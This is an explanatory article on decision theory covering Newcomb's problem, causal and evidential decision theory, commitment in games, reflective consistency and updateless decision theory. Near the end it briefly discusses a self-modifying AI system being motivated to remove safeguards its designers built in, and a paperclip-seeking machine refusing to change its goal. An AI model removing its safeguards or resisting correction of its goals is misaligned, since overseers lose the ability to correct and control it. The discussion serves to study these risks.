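# Reflective consistency of decision procedures and its conflict with winning in adversarial games

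## Decision rules, predictors and commitment

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, firm, state or computer program, should choose when it does not know everything that affects the outcome. Most of the field compares acts and asks which is best given what the agent believes and wants. A smaller literature compares the rules agents use to pick their acts, and asks whether an agent that reasons well would be content with its own rule. A rule is reflectively consistent if an agent that uses it does not wish to use a different one. Several writers treat this property as a condition of rationality, and expect agents that have it to do better than agents that lack it. Both ideas are harder to defend when the agent faces an opponent, because an opponent who knows how the agent decides can use that knowledge against it, whether or not the agent approves of its own rule.

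### Expected utility and two ways to compute it

A utility is a number that measures how much an agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent performs the act. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. If she spends a dull week studying, passing has a utility of 1 for her and failing −8. If she spends the week having fun, passing has a utility of 5 and failing −2. She thinks she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she does not. The expected utility of studying is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

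A student might reason that, whether she is going to pass or fail, she is better off having fun than studying. One act dominates another if it does better in every possible state of the world, so if the states are passing and failing, not studying dominates studying. The argument is plainly bad because whether she passes depends on whether she studies. Much of what follows is about which kinds of dependence make a dominance argument fail.

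An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before it makes an observation. Updating means replacing them with probabilities conditional on what the agent has seen, which form its posterior. Suppose a drawer holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin, and an agent draws one at random. Its prior probability that a toss will land heads is 3/4. If the first toss lands heads, the coin is more likely to be the two-headed one, and the agent's probability of heads on the next toss rises to 5/6. The first toss is evidence about the second but has no effect on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* uses a similar coin to distinguish evidence from causation.

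A decision procedure is the rule an agent uses to turn its beliefs and preferences into a choice. A policy assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. Suppose a driver can take either of two roads to work and will first hear on the radio which one has a traffic jam. The driver has two actions but four policies: always take the first road, always take the second, take whichever road is reported clear, or take whichever is reported jammed.

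The two classical decision procedures both maximize expected utility, and they disagree about which probabilities belong in the average. Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells the agent to choose the act that, taken as evidence, gives the highest expected utility. For an act *a* and possible outcomes *o*, the quantity it maximizes is

EU_evidential(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

where P(o | a) is the ordinary conditional probability of the outcome given the act. Causal decision theory (CDT) tells the agent to choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility:

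EU_causal(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) · U(o)

The "do" operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses it to compare the rival rules. To compute P(o | do(a)), the agent takes its model of the world, sets the act to *a* directly, recalculates everything the act causes, and leaves the rest unchanged. The calculation therefore ignores any correlation that does not run through the act's effects. The philosopher David Lewis proposed much the same rule without the operator. His agent lists every hypothesis *K* about how the things it cares about depend causally on its act, and maximizes Σ P(K) · U(K and a).

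Both procedures use probabilities that account for everything the agent has observed. The two formulas agree for the student, since studying is evidence of passing only because it helps cause passing.

### Newcomb's problem

The formulas give different answers in a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take box B alone or both box A and box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. Before the agent chooses, a predictor who has been right about such choices 99% of the time puts the million in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent will take box B alone, and she cannot change the contents afterward.

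| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let utility be proportional to money. An agent who follows EDT asks how things probably stand, given each choice. If she takes only box B, the predictor very likely foresaw it:

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

If she takes both, the predictor very likely foresaw that instead:

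0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So she takes one box. An agent who follows CDT knows that nothing he does now can change what is in box B, so he uses the same probability *p* that it holds the million for both options. Taking only box B is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The second figure is $1,000 larger whatever *p* is, so he takes both boxes.

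Both sides accept the arithmetic. A hundred one-boxers can expect to win about $99 million between them, and a hundred two-boxers about $1.1 million. Yet for each of those two hundred people, the two boxes together held exactly $1,000 more than box B alone. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that a friend who could see into box B would advise every one of them to take both. The book also reports that philosophers have argued about the case for more than fifty years without reaching a consensus.

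The conflict arises even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. If she is right with probability *q*, one-boxing has the higher evidential expected utility whenever *q* is above 50.05%, an accuracy that a perceptive acquaintance might reach.

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) constructed a case called Newcomb's Soda, which suggests that EDT is not always the best rule for people who want to be rich. A clinical trial randomly assigns each subject one of two sodas. One produces a subconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, the other for vanilla. Each subject then picks an ice cream. Everyone who drank the chocolate soda receives $1,000,000 at the end of the study, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. Of the earlier subjects who chose chocolate, 90% had drunk the chocolate soda, and of those who chose vanilla, 90% had drunk the vanilla soda.

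For EDT, chocolate is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and vanilla 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000, so the evidential agent eats chocolate. But nobody predicted her choice, and it can't change which soda she drank. She gives up $1,000 only to get evidence that she will receive the $1,000,000. The causal agent eats vanilla and gets the $1,000. In an older example with the same structure, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both the wish to smoke and cancer. An agent following EDT in its plain form would not smoke.

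### The Prisoner's Dilemma and equilibrium

Newcomb's predictor wants nothing. Game theory deals with agents who face other agents with aims of their own, and its stock example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players, each out of contact with the other, must cooperate or defect. In the one-shot version they play once and never meet again, so neither can punish or reward the other later. Take these payoffs, with the row player's first:

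| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the choice that yields the most for a player, given the other player's move. Defection is the best response to either move, because it yields 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing their choice alone. John Nash proposed it in 1951 as a general solution concept for games (Myerson, 2009, *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*). The only Nash equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection, which gives each player 1 point. Both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 3 points each, but then either could get 5 by defecting alone.

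CDT recommends defecting for the same reason it recommends taking both boxes. If the other player cooperates with probability *p*, and the agent cannot influence this, defecting is worth 1 + 4*p* and cooperating 3*p*, so defecting is always better by 1 + *p*. Now suppose the players are psychological twins who know they reason alike, and each expects to match the other with probability *q*. Under EDT, cooperating is worth 3*q* and defecting 5 − 4*q*, so EDT recommends cooperating when *q* exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. For twins who match 99% of the time, cooperating is worth 2.97 and defecting 1.04. Lewis observed in 1979 that each twin in effect faces Newcomb's problem, with the other twin's move in place of the money in box B.

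### When fewer options are worth more

An agent may have reason to give up options when it deals with other agents, though not when it acts alone. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, the economist Thomas Schelling quotes his own early statement of the idea: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his best-known illustration, a general burns the bridges behind his troops so that they cannot retreat, and an enemy who sees the smoke has to plan for a fight to the end. The Nobel Prize (2018) website's background paper on Schelling's work gives a commercial example, in which a firm's owners send a manager with limited powers to negotiate. He can truthfully reply to most demands that he has no authority to grant them.

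A small game devised by the philosopher Edward McClennen and reproduced by Yudkowsky shows where the gain comes from. The moves have plainer names here. The first player either trusts or guards, and the second player then either holds back or exploits.

| | Second player holds back | Second player exploits |
|---|---|---|
| First player trusts | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| First player guards | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

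Exploiting is the second player's best response to either move, because it gives him 4 rather than 3 if the first player trusts and 2 rather than 1 if she guards. The first player can work this out, so she guards, and each gets 2. If the second player destroys his ability to exploit before the game begins, the first player can get 4 by trusting or 3 by guarding. She therefore trusts, and he gets 3 instead of 2. He would still gain if destroying that ability reduced his payoff to 2.8.

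A commitment here is a step that fixes a later action so that the agent will not reconsider it. Yudkowsky notes that the second player's commitment must make him hold back, and that the first player must know it will. If he commits in secret, she still guards, he holds back anyway, and he receives 1, his lowest payoff in the table. The commitment therefore has to be visible, and *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2005* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2005) credits Schelling with showing that a party can gain by "overtly" worsening its own options. The second player does even better by committing to hold back if she trusts and exploit if she guards, because she then receives 4 if she trusts and only 2 if she guards.

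Threats have the same structure. In an example from the Alignment Forum's entry on updateless decision theory, Alice warns Bob that she will hunt him down if he steals from her. Once he has stolen something small, hunting him down would only add to her loss, so CDT recommends letting it go. If Bob expects her to follow CDT, the warning does not deter him. If she could bind herself to carry it out, and he knew it, he would not steal and she would never have to hunt him. The situation is more complicated when both sides can bind themselves, as in Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve.

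All of these gains come from somebody else's reaction. Take that away and they disappear. Suppose that nobody predicts the agent or responds to it, so that a given act has the same results however and whenever the agent settled on it. If *B* is a smaller menu cut from the full menu *A*, then

max EU over B ≤ max EU over A

because every option in *B* was available in *A* too. Cutting the menu may do no harm, if the lost options were bad ones, but it cannot help.

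Deciding early is no better. Let one of the driver's two roads have a jam, each with probability one half, and let the trip take 60 minutes with a jam and 20 without. If she commits herself to a road at breakfast, she will spend 40 minutes on average. If she waits for an accurate traffic report, she will spend 20. With a worthless report she would be back at 40, which is no worse than committing. In symbols, with *x* for what she may observe,

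Σ P(x) · max EU(a | x) ≥ max Σ P(x) · EU(a | x)

where each maximum is over acts *a*. The left side is the value of waiting and the right side the value of choosing one act in advance. The inequality holds because an agent that waits can always do what it would have committed itself to do. Yudkowsky puts the practical upshot in terms of cost: if agents who decide at different times experience the same outcome, none of them can do reliably better by paying to decide early.

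The result covers an ordinary expected-utility maximizer. "Ordinary" here excludes two kinds of agent, one of which expects its preferences to change. Ulysses, for example, had himself tied to the mast because he knew the Sirens would change what he wanted, and the ropes would work even if no opponent saw them. The second player in McClennen's game, by contrast, prefers 4 to 3 both before and during the game.

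The other exception is an agent who treats her acts as evidence about things they do not cause. In Newcomb's Soda, an evidential agent knows before she drinks anything that committing to an ice cream flavor gives no evidence about which soda the trial will assign her. Committing to vanilla is then worth $501,000 to her, and committing to chocolate $500,000. But if she leaves the choice until later, she will eat chocolate. She would therefore pay up to $1,000 beforehand to commit to vanilla, even though no one in the problem predicts her choice.

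Newcomb's problem itself belongs with the games, since the predictor does respond to the agent. Suppose a causal agent learns about the boxes a day early, before the predictor has studied him, and can bind himself to take only box B. The binding would be one of the causes of the prediction, so CDT's formula values it at $990,000, against $11,000 for arriving unbound and taking both boxes. He does not need to announce it, because the predictor can detect it by studying him. Once she has sealed the boxes and left, under the same formula, an unbound agent does better by taking both.

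### Three newer procedures

Agents cannot always arrange a commitment in time, and devices for making one cost money. Three more recent decision procedures are meant to provide the benefit of commitment without the device. In Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT), the agent chooses as though it were fixing the output of its decision algorithm everywhere that algorithm is computed, including inside a predictor's model of the agent. Its successor, functional decision theory (FDT), keeps the form of the CDT formula but applies the "do" to the output of the agent's decision function instead of to the physical act, so that a good prediction of the act varies along with the act. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) first described updateless decision theory (UDT), in which the agent chooses the action or policy that looks best from its prior, without first conditioning on its observations.

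EDT, TDT and FDT all take only box B in Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's soda problem, TDT and FDT agree with CDT and choose the ice cream that comes with $1,000. The soda doesn't model anyone's reasoning, so they treat which soda they drank as a settled fact.

UDT does not update, but this usually makes no difference to the choice. If the driver ranks her four policies at breakfast, "follow the report" comes first, at 20 minutes, and she takes the same road as a driver who hears the report and then updates. The two methods can lead to different choices when someone else's behaviour depends on what she would have done after a report she never heard.

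## What reflective consistency demands

An agent can compare decision procedures the way it compares other options, by asking which would get it more of what it wants. Yudkowsky used this comparison to define reflective consistency. He wrote that a decision algorithm is reflectively inconsistent "whenever an agent using that algorithm wishes she possessed ...".

The agent uses her current procedure, beliefs and preferences to make the comparison, and she need not be able to act on the result. A computer program with access to its own source code could replace its procedure, but a person may only be able to regret hers. Someone who expects to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but wishes in advance that she were going to take one, is reflectively inconsistent even if she can do nothing about it.

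A decision procedure isn't reflectively inconsistent just because an agent who uses it does worse than other people. In a medical example of Yudkowsky's, a gene causes people both to chew gum and to develop throat abscesses, while the gum itself gives some protection. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die of abscesses, against 99% of those who don't. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. A causal agent with the gene chews gum and expects to fare much worse than most people who avoid it. She may wish she had different genes, but she doesn't wish for a different procedure, because one that made her avoid gum would raise her risk of death from 89% to 99%.

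### Plans and the agents who keep them

An agent is dynamically consistent if its later choices carry out the plans it made earlier. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, credits the economist Robert Strotz with a classic argument that an agent will fail to be consistent in this way unless it discounts future rewards by the same proportion for each unit of delay. Otherwise, it will prefer one option in advance and another when the time comes, and someone can charge it for changing its mind.

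Yudkowsky uses the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about preferences between gambles, to describe a game in which a player's preference can reverse within five minutes. A switch starts at Y. At noon someone rolls a hundred-sided die, and the game ends without a prize if the die shows more than 34. Otherwise, at 12:05, the player receives $2,400 if the switch is at Y, or a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500 if it is at X. Before the roll, Y therefore offers a 34% chance of $2,400 and X a 33% chance of $2,500, and many people prefer X. After a roll of 34 or less, Y offers $2,400 for certain, and many of the same people prefer Y.

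An expected-utility maximizer can't switch preferences like this. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, both comparisons depend on whether 33 × U($2,500) is larger than 34 × U($2,400).

A player who does change sides may be naive, sophisticated or resolute. A naive player doesn't foresee the change, so she pays a penny before noon to move the switch to X, then another after the roll to move it back. She has spent two cents to end up where she would have been if she had done nothing.

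A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will do later and plans accordingly. She knows she would move the switch back, so she leaves it at Y and keeps her money. *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models* (2023) treats such an agent's choices as the equilibrium of a game between the preferences she holds at different times.

A resolute chooser pays one penny to move the switch to X and then leaves it there, because that was her plan.

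The sophisticated chooser is dynamically consistent, because she makes only plans that she will carry out. Yet before noon she would still rather have the 33% chance of $2,500, and she misses it only because of how she will choose at 12:05. She would rewrite herself to leave the switch alone if she could, and would pay for a lock if she couldn't. McClennen concluded that resolute choosers do better than sophisticated ones because they don't have to buy locks. Yudkowsky thinks it is better still to decide in a way that gives the same answer at both times, so that the agent has no temptation to resist.

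Yudkowsky uses "dynamically consistent" more strictly. He calls an agent dynamically inconsistent if it would pay to settle a choice early when people who make the same choice late get the same result. By that standard, the sophisticated chooser fails too, and every dynamically inconsistent agent is also reflectively inconsistent, because it wishes its later self would decide differently.

### Fear of changing one's mind and influence over an opponent

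The second player in McClennen's game would also pay for a lock, but he would do so to change what the first player does. Without a lock, she guards against him and he gets 2. With one, she trusts him and he gets 3. Throughout the game he prefers exploiting her to holding back, so he has no change in his own preferences to fear.

A causal decision theorist can use this difference to defend CDT. The causal agent who would pay to bind himself before Newcomb's problem always prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000. He values the early decision because it causes the predictor to fill the box, which a late decision doesn't do. On this view, his earlier and later selves don't disagree, because they are judging two acts with different effects.

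Newcomb's problem, however, is closer to the switch in one respect. A silent resolution is enough for the causal agent because the predictor will detect it, whereas such a resolution is useless to McClennen's second player.

| | Does the agent expect a change of preference? | Is a private resolution enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Switch game | Yes | Yes |
| McClennen's game | No | No |
| Newcomb's problem | No | Yes |

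Yudkowsky bases his argument on the last column. People who resolve in advance to take one box do no better than people who just take one box on the day, since the predictor foresees both. He therefore considers any payment for deciding early a waste and a sign of dynamic inconsistency. The causal theorist answers that only the early resolver caused the million to be there. Yudkowsky replies that the evidential agent in Newcomb's Soda has a similar excuse, because her early and late choices provide different evidence. He argues that anyone who rejects one excuse should reject the other.

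The two sides can agree about reflective consistency without resolving this. An agent who follows causal decision theory expects to do badly on Newcomb's problem and would rather face it with a different decision procedure.

### The procedure CDT chooses for itself

A causal agent who would bind himself before the predictor studies him has the same reason to edit his procedure. If he keeps CDT but adds an exception to take only box B in Newcomb's problem, he can expect $990,000 instead of $11,000. The exception doesn't affect his other choices, so he would pay up to $979,000 for it. Once the boxes are sealed, adding it would gain him nothing and lose him $1,000.

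He might prefer some third procedure to both CDT and the version with the exception. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) worked out which procedure he would choose if he could have any. In their example, an agent that follows CDT can rewrite itself at time 1. At time 2 somebody copies it. At time 3 the original and the copy can each rewrite themselves, and at time 4 they play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Neither can tell which of them is the original.

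At time 1, the copy will inherit any change the agent makes to itself. If the agent stays as it is, both will defect and it will get 1. If it rewrites itself to cooperate, both will cooperate and it will get 2, so it rewrites itself.

Now suppose the agent missed that chance. At time 3 its choice no longer affects the copy. If the copy will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting 2*p* + 1, so the agent does not modify itself. The copy reasons in the same way, so both defect and each gets 1. The agent wants the same things at both times, but when it imagines acting otherwise at time 3, it holds the copy's behavior fixed, whereas at time 1 it treats that behavior as an effect of its choice.

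At any time *t*, CDT favors a successor that will always do what would have been best according to a causal calculation made at *t*. Decision theorists call this successor "son of CDT". It takes account of predictions people make by studying the agent after *t* but ignores predictions they made earlier.

For example, suppose the agent rewrites itself at noon and faces two separate Newcomb problems the next day. One predictor studied it at 9 a.m. and the other at 3 p.m., and each is right 99% of the time. At noon, the contents of the first predictor's box are already settled, but the contents of the second predictor's box depend on the rewrite. The rewritten agent therefore takes both boxes from the first predictor and only one from the second.

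| | Studied at 9 a.m. | Studied at 3 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, unchanged | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Its successor | $11,000 | $990,000 |
| An agent that always takes one box | $990,000 | $990,000 |

Yudkowsky and Soares summarize the advice as to stop using CDT for future dilemmas but keep using it in any Newcomblike problem already under way.

The successor does not want to change itself to take only one of the first predictor's boxes. It evaluates every choice as it would have at noon, and by that standard taking both boxes gains $1,000. The successor is therefore reflectively consistent, but it still earns far less from the first predictor than an agent that takes one box.

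An opponent can exploit the gap. In Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail case, a researcher has obtained the original code of a wealthy trading program. He can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the program pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident of being paid. After he has taken the code, but before he decides whether to release the virus, the program can rewrite itself to refuse to pay.

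If the program follows CDT or any successor CDT would choose, it declines the rewrite. The researcher bases his forecast on a model of the original code, and nothing the program does now can affect that model. If the virus arrives anyway, paying costs $100 million and refusing costs $150 million, so the rewrite seems to have no benefit and could lose the program $50 million. If the program were sure that the researcher's model of it would also decline, it would pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite. The researcher foresees that the program will decline, so he releases the virus and collects the $100 million.

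### More than one procedure passes

*Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (Yudkowsky, 2016) lists CDT's successor and UDT as procedures that both seem to be reflectively consistent, in different ways. Agents with very different goals can also endorse themselves. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he can foresee the killings and objects to them now. A machine that wanted only paperclips would likewise refuse to become one that wanted something else. The same applies to priors, since an agent that updates in the standard way wants its copies to start from its own prior or an updated version of it. An agent may therefore endorse its own goals, prior or decision procedure even when other people think they are badly mistaken.

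Reflective stability is a stronger property than reflective consistency. A feature of an agent is reflectively stable if agents that have it will approve only replacements that have it too. A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility is above some threshold, say 10, and otherwise does nothing. It would approve a copy of itself that it expected to deliver 11, so it is reflectively consistent. But it would just as readily approve an expected-utility maximizer that it expected to deliver 15, so its satisficing is not reflectively stable. The paperclip machine's goal is stable under ordinary circumstances, because a replacement with another goal would make fewer paperclips.

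### Theories that recommend themselves

Philosophers have studied almost the same requirement, which they call self-recommendation. Brian Skyrms pointed out in 1982 that choosing a decision method is itself a decision problem, so one can use a method to decide whether to adopt it. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2009) made the idea precise. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem, and a perspective is a set of probabilities and utilities. A decision rule is self-recommending from a perspective if the comprehensive strategies its followers might carry out are among those the rule ranks highest from that perspective.

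Meacham doesn't expect any rule to pass from every perspective. An agent may know that a coin landed heads and that she will forget this before she can bet on it. She would prefer always betting on heads to the strategy that EDT will give her, but the fault is in her memory. An agent who cares about happiness now and expects to care only about money later has a similar reason to want a different strategy. So does an alcoholic who would enjoy an evening at the bar if he could trust himself not to drink. Meacham therefore considers only agents who expect to update normally, keep the same utilities and follow the rule.

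Even for these agents, he finds that EDT and CDT both fail. EDT fails in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. Once an evidential agent sees what is in the boxes, her choice is no longer evidence about their contents, so she takes both. The predictor expects this, so she usually gets $1,000. Before she looks, EDT gives a higher value to a rule of taking only the first box whatever she sees, because people who follow it usually get $1,000,000.

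For CDT he uses Satan's Apple, a puzzle with no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, the first half the apple, the next a quarter and so on, and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she loses her place in Eden, a loss of 10. Whatever she does about the other pieces, accepting one more adds its value and cannot turn a finite number into an infinite one. Under CDT she should therefore accept every piece, which leaves her at −9. Yet in advance CDT ranks a rule of stopping after 100 pieces higher, because it would give her almost 1. Both theories would pass for agents who can bind themselves, though Meacham argues against making that exemption.

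Pettigrew treats the choice of a theory as a decision problem. The options are decision theories, the states are the problems the agent might face, and a theory's utility in a state is the utility of whatever it would select there. He objects to rejecting a theory for one bad sequence of choices, such as the one that costs the naive chooser two cents, because the theory might do well enough elsewhere to compensate. This objection has less force when the agent can choose a patched procedure. CDT with an exception for Newcomb's problem does as well as CDT on every other problem. A causal agent who thinks there is any chance of facing Newcomb's problem later will therefore prefer the patched version, without having to weigh gains in some cases against losses in others.

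Pettigrew found that expected utility theory recommends itself, while a leading theory that allows for attitudes to risk does not, and neither do most theories for agents who hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. But Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025), in *Choosing How to Choose*, found that the popular rules for agents with a range of probabilities never straightforwardly undermine themselves, though they often require the agent to choose as an expected-utility maximizer would. Neither paper shows that CDT or EDT is reflectively consistent in Newcomb's problem. The result in favor of expected utility theory applies to the statistician Leonard Savage's version, which assumes that the state of the world is independent of the option chosen, and Newcomb's problem violates that assumption.

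### Too strict and too lenient

Almost no decision procedure could meet a requirement to endorse itself in every conceivable situation. Yudkowsky shows this with a case he calls the Alphabetical Box, in which a superintelligent being offers a mother two boxes. Box A contains $1,000 and box B contains $2,000. The being will kill her daughter unless she chooses box A because it comes first alphabetically. It can read her thoughts, so choosing box A to save her daughter doesn't count.

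A human mother might be unable to comply. If she could edit her own procedure, she would add a rule to pick alphabetically on that occasion without thinking about consequences. So maximizing expected utility meets the definition of reflective inconsistency in this situation. Yudkowsky doesn't think the case reveals a defect in expected utility maximization, and he would think less of a procedure that did not make the change. One can describe a being with a similar grudge against any procedure.

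Reflective consistency alone is also too easy to satisfy. An agent that always takes the alphabetically first option will choose its decision theory the same way. Yudkowsky jokes in a footnote that no decision theory comes before "alphabetical", so the agent keeps the one it has.

An agent may also pass because it values its own way of thinking. Isaac Asimov once said that he would take only box A in Newcomb's problem, leaving the possible million behind. Yudkowsky imagines a causal agent so proud of reasoning clearly that no sum could persuade him to change. This agent is reflectively consistent, but only because he attaches enormous utility to the procedure itself. To exclude such cases, we must ask whether an agent that cares only about outcomes would keep the procedure.

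Some poor procedures still pass that test. Under maximin, an agent chooses the option whose worst outcome is best. Pettigrew describes two choices in a row. The first is between 1 unit of utility for certain and a bet that pays 3 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The second is the same, except that the bet pays 3 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. A maximin agent takes the certain unit each time, for a total of 2, although the two bets together pay 3 whatever the weather. Maximin still recommends itself. If the agent might face a problem in which every option pays 0, the worst case for every decision theory is 0, so none is better than maximin by maximin's standard. Pettigrew therefore uses the test only to eliminate theories, and treats a pass as weak evidence.

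### Fair problems

Because the test is too strict, Yudkowsky applies it only to fair problems. He calls a problem fair if doing worse than others on it reflects badly on an agent's rationality. The shortfall must be systematic, which excludes doing worse than a lucky lottery winner, and the agent must be able to foresee it. This definition doesn't settle which problems are fair, and he considers two ways to decide.

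A problem is action-determined if its payoffs depend on the agent only through the acts it has already performed. The student's exam is an example if the grade depends only on what she does. A problem is decision-determined if the payoffs may also depend on what sort of choice the agent will make at a point it will actually reach. Newcomb's problem qualifies because the payoff depends on which boxes the agent will take, first through the prediction and then through the act itself. Every action-determined problem is decision-determined, but not the reverse. In both classes, the payoffs don't depend on how the agent arrives at its choice, so the Alphabetical Box belongs to neither.

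The condition applies to the mechanism that produces the payoffs, and a record of past results can mislead. Suppose everyone who took one vaccine was ill for a week and everyone who took another was ill for a month. The second might still cure people with a certain genotype in a day, if no one with that genotype has tried it. The mechanism can involve chance. A predictor who fills box B with 90% probability for anyone who will take one box is still responding only to the choice. Nozick's original predictor also responded to how the agent decided. He left box B empty if he expected the agent to flip a coin, so strictly speaking that version isn't decision-determined.

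Yudkowsky's decision-determined class leaves out some problems that seem equally fair. In a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the predictor puts in the million only if she expects that the agent, on seeing it, would leave the $1,000 behind. An agent who would take both boxes finds the million missing. He never faces the choice that determined his payoff, so the problem falls outside Yudkowsky's class. Yet the predictor still cares only about what he would choose. In a wider sense, a problem is fair if its payoffs depend on what the agent decides or would decide, and not on how he reaches the decision.

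| Kind of problem | What the payoffs may depend on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action-determined | Acts the agent has performed | The student's exam |
| Decision-determined | Also choices it will make | Newcomb's problem |
| Fair in the wider sense | Also choices it would have made in situations that never arise | The transparent boxes |
| Unfair | How it reaches its choices | The Alphabetical Box |

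Whether CDT is reflectively consistent depends on which problems one considers. Yudkowsky holds that causal agents are reflectively consistent on action-determined problems, and that no other kind of agent can outperform them there. Satan's Apple is an exception. It is action-determined, because Eve's fate depends only on which pieces she has taken, but it requires infinitely many choices. On decision-determined problems, a causal agent can want to be a different kind of agent even when he has only one choice to make.

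Yudkowsky describes the kind of agent he would want to be, which he calls Gloria. She knows exactly how the problem works. She looks up what happens to agents who make each choice, then picks the choice with the highest expected utility. In Newcomb's problem she takes one box, even if she first hears about the boxes after the predictor has left, when a causal agent would take both. No one can systematically do better than Gloria on decision-determined problems, so she has no reason to want another procedure.

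Yudkowsky argues that a causal agent who can make resolutions in advance would turn himself into Gloria by resolving to do what she would do in every problem of this kind. Soares and Fallenstein's result shows that his resolution would not cover every such problem, because a causal agent has no reason to extend it to predictions people have already made about him. Gloria takes one box in those cases too.

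The definition of Gloria also works only if there is a fixed outcome for agents who make each choice. There is one when she faces a predictor that has no goals of its own. But if two Glorias play Chicken, what happens to the first if she drives straight depends on whether the second would swerve, which depends on what the second expects the first to do. The definition therefore doesn't determine what either of them will do.

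## The case for requiring a procedure to endorse itself

Yudkowsky, Soares, Dai and others think that an agent who wishes she decided differently has found a fault in the way she decides. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) treat this as a condition of rationality, under which a decision theory is in some sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to another. They call the condition rather strict.

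Choosing a decision procedure is itself a decision, so an agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) can apply CDT to that choice. He may find that another procedure would get him more. He then cannot follow CDT in everything, because he must either keep it when it recommends switching or switch and stop being a causal agent. This problem never arises for an agent whose procedure ranks itself first.

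An agent whose procedure endorses itself may also save money on commitment devices. The second player in McClennen's game could keep the 0.2 that his device cost him if he were disposed to hold back when trusted and the first player knew it. Yudkowsky and Soares claim this advantage for FDT, arguing that agents who use it need no binding commitments because they can adopt the best disposition on the spot. As with a private resolution, the saving depends on whether the other side can tell how the agent decides.

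The commitments a causal agent would accept also help show which correlations should matter to a decision. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering him two. One binds him to take a single box in Newcomb's problem and takes effect before the prediction. The other binds him not to smoke in the case where a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, and takes effect before the cancer spreads. He would readily accept the first but refuse the second, because it would do nothing for his health. They conclude that a predictor and a lesion differ in a way that should affect the choice.

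Functional decision theory (FDT) treats Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem differently because the predictor has a model of the agent's reasoning and the lesion does not. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. An FDT agent sees her decision and an accurate prediction of it as related in the same way. She therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion problem, without having precommitted to either.

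The third argument is that an agent that can rewrite itself will not keep a procedure it rejects. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry on the LessWrong forum, an AI system whose plans conflict with its later choices has an incentive to modify itself, which is risky. Demski and colleagues have the same worry about safeguards, because a designer who builds one into an AI system needs to know that the system won't be motivated to remove it. They say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has those properties is not motivated to change them, by analogy with a repeating pattern of floor tiles.

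This last argument counts against CDT more clearly than it supports UDT. The successor that CDT chooses for itself is also stable, even though it ignores predictions made before the rewrite. Preferring UDT to that successor requires a reason to care about cases where it is already too late to make a useful commitment.

### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes such a case. Demski and colleagues use a version with smaller sums, in which Omega, a powerful being who can predict the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives her $100 only if she would have paid on heads. The agent knows all this. The coin has landed heads, and Omega is asking for the money.

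Before the toss, a policy of paying on heads is worth

0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the agent has seen heads and updated, the calculation changes:

| | Weight on heads | Weight on tails | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | 1/2 | 1/2 | $45 | $0 |
| After heads, with updating | 1 | 0 | −$10 | $0 |

An agent who follows CDT refuses, because paying would only lose her $10. An agent who follows EDT refuses too. She already knows that the coin landed heads, so paying can't be evidence that she will receive $100. Omega can foresee both refusals, so neither agent would have received anything on tails.

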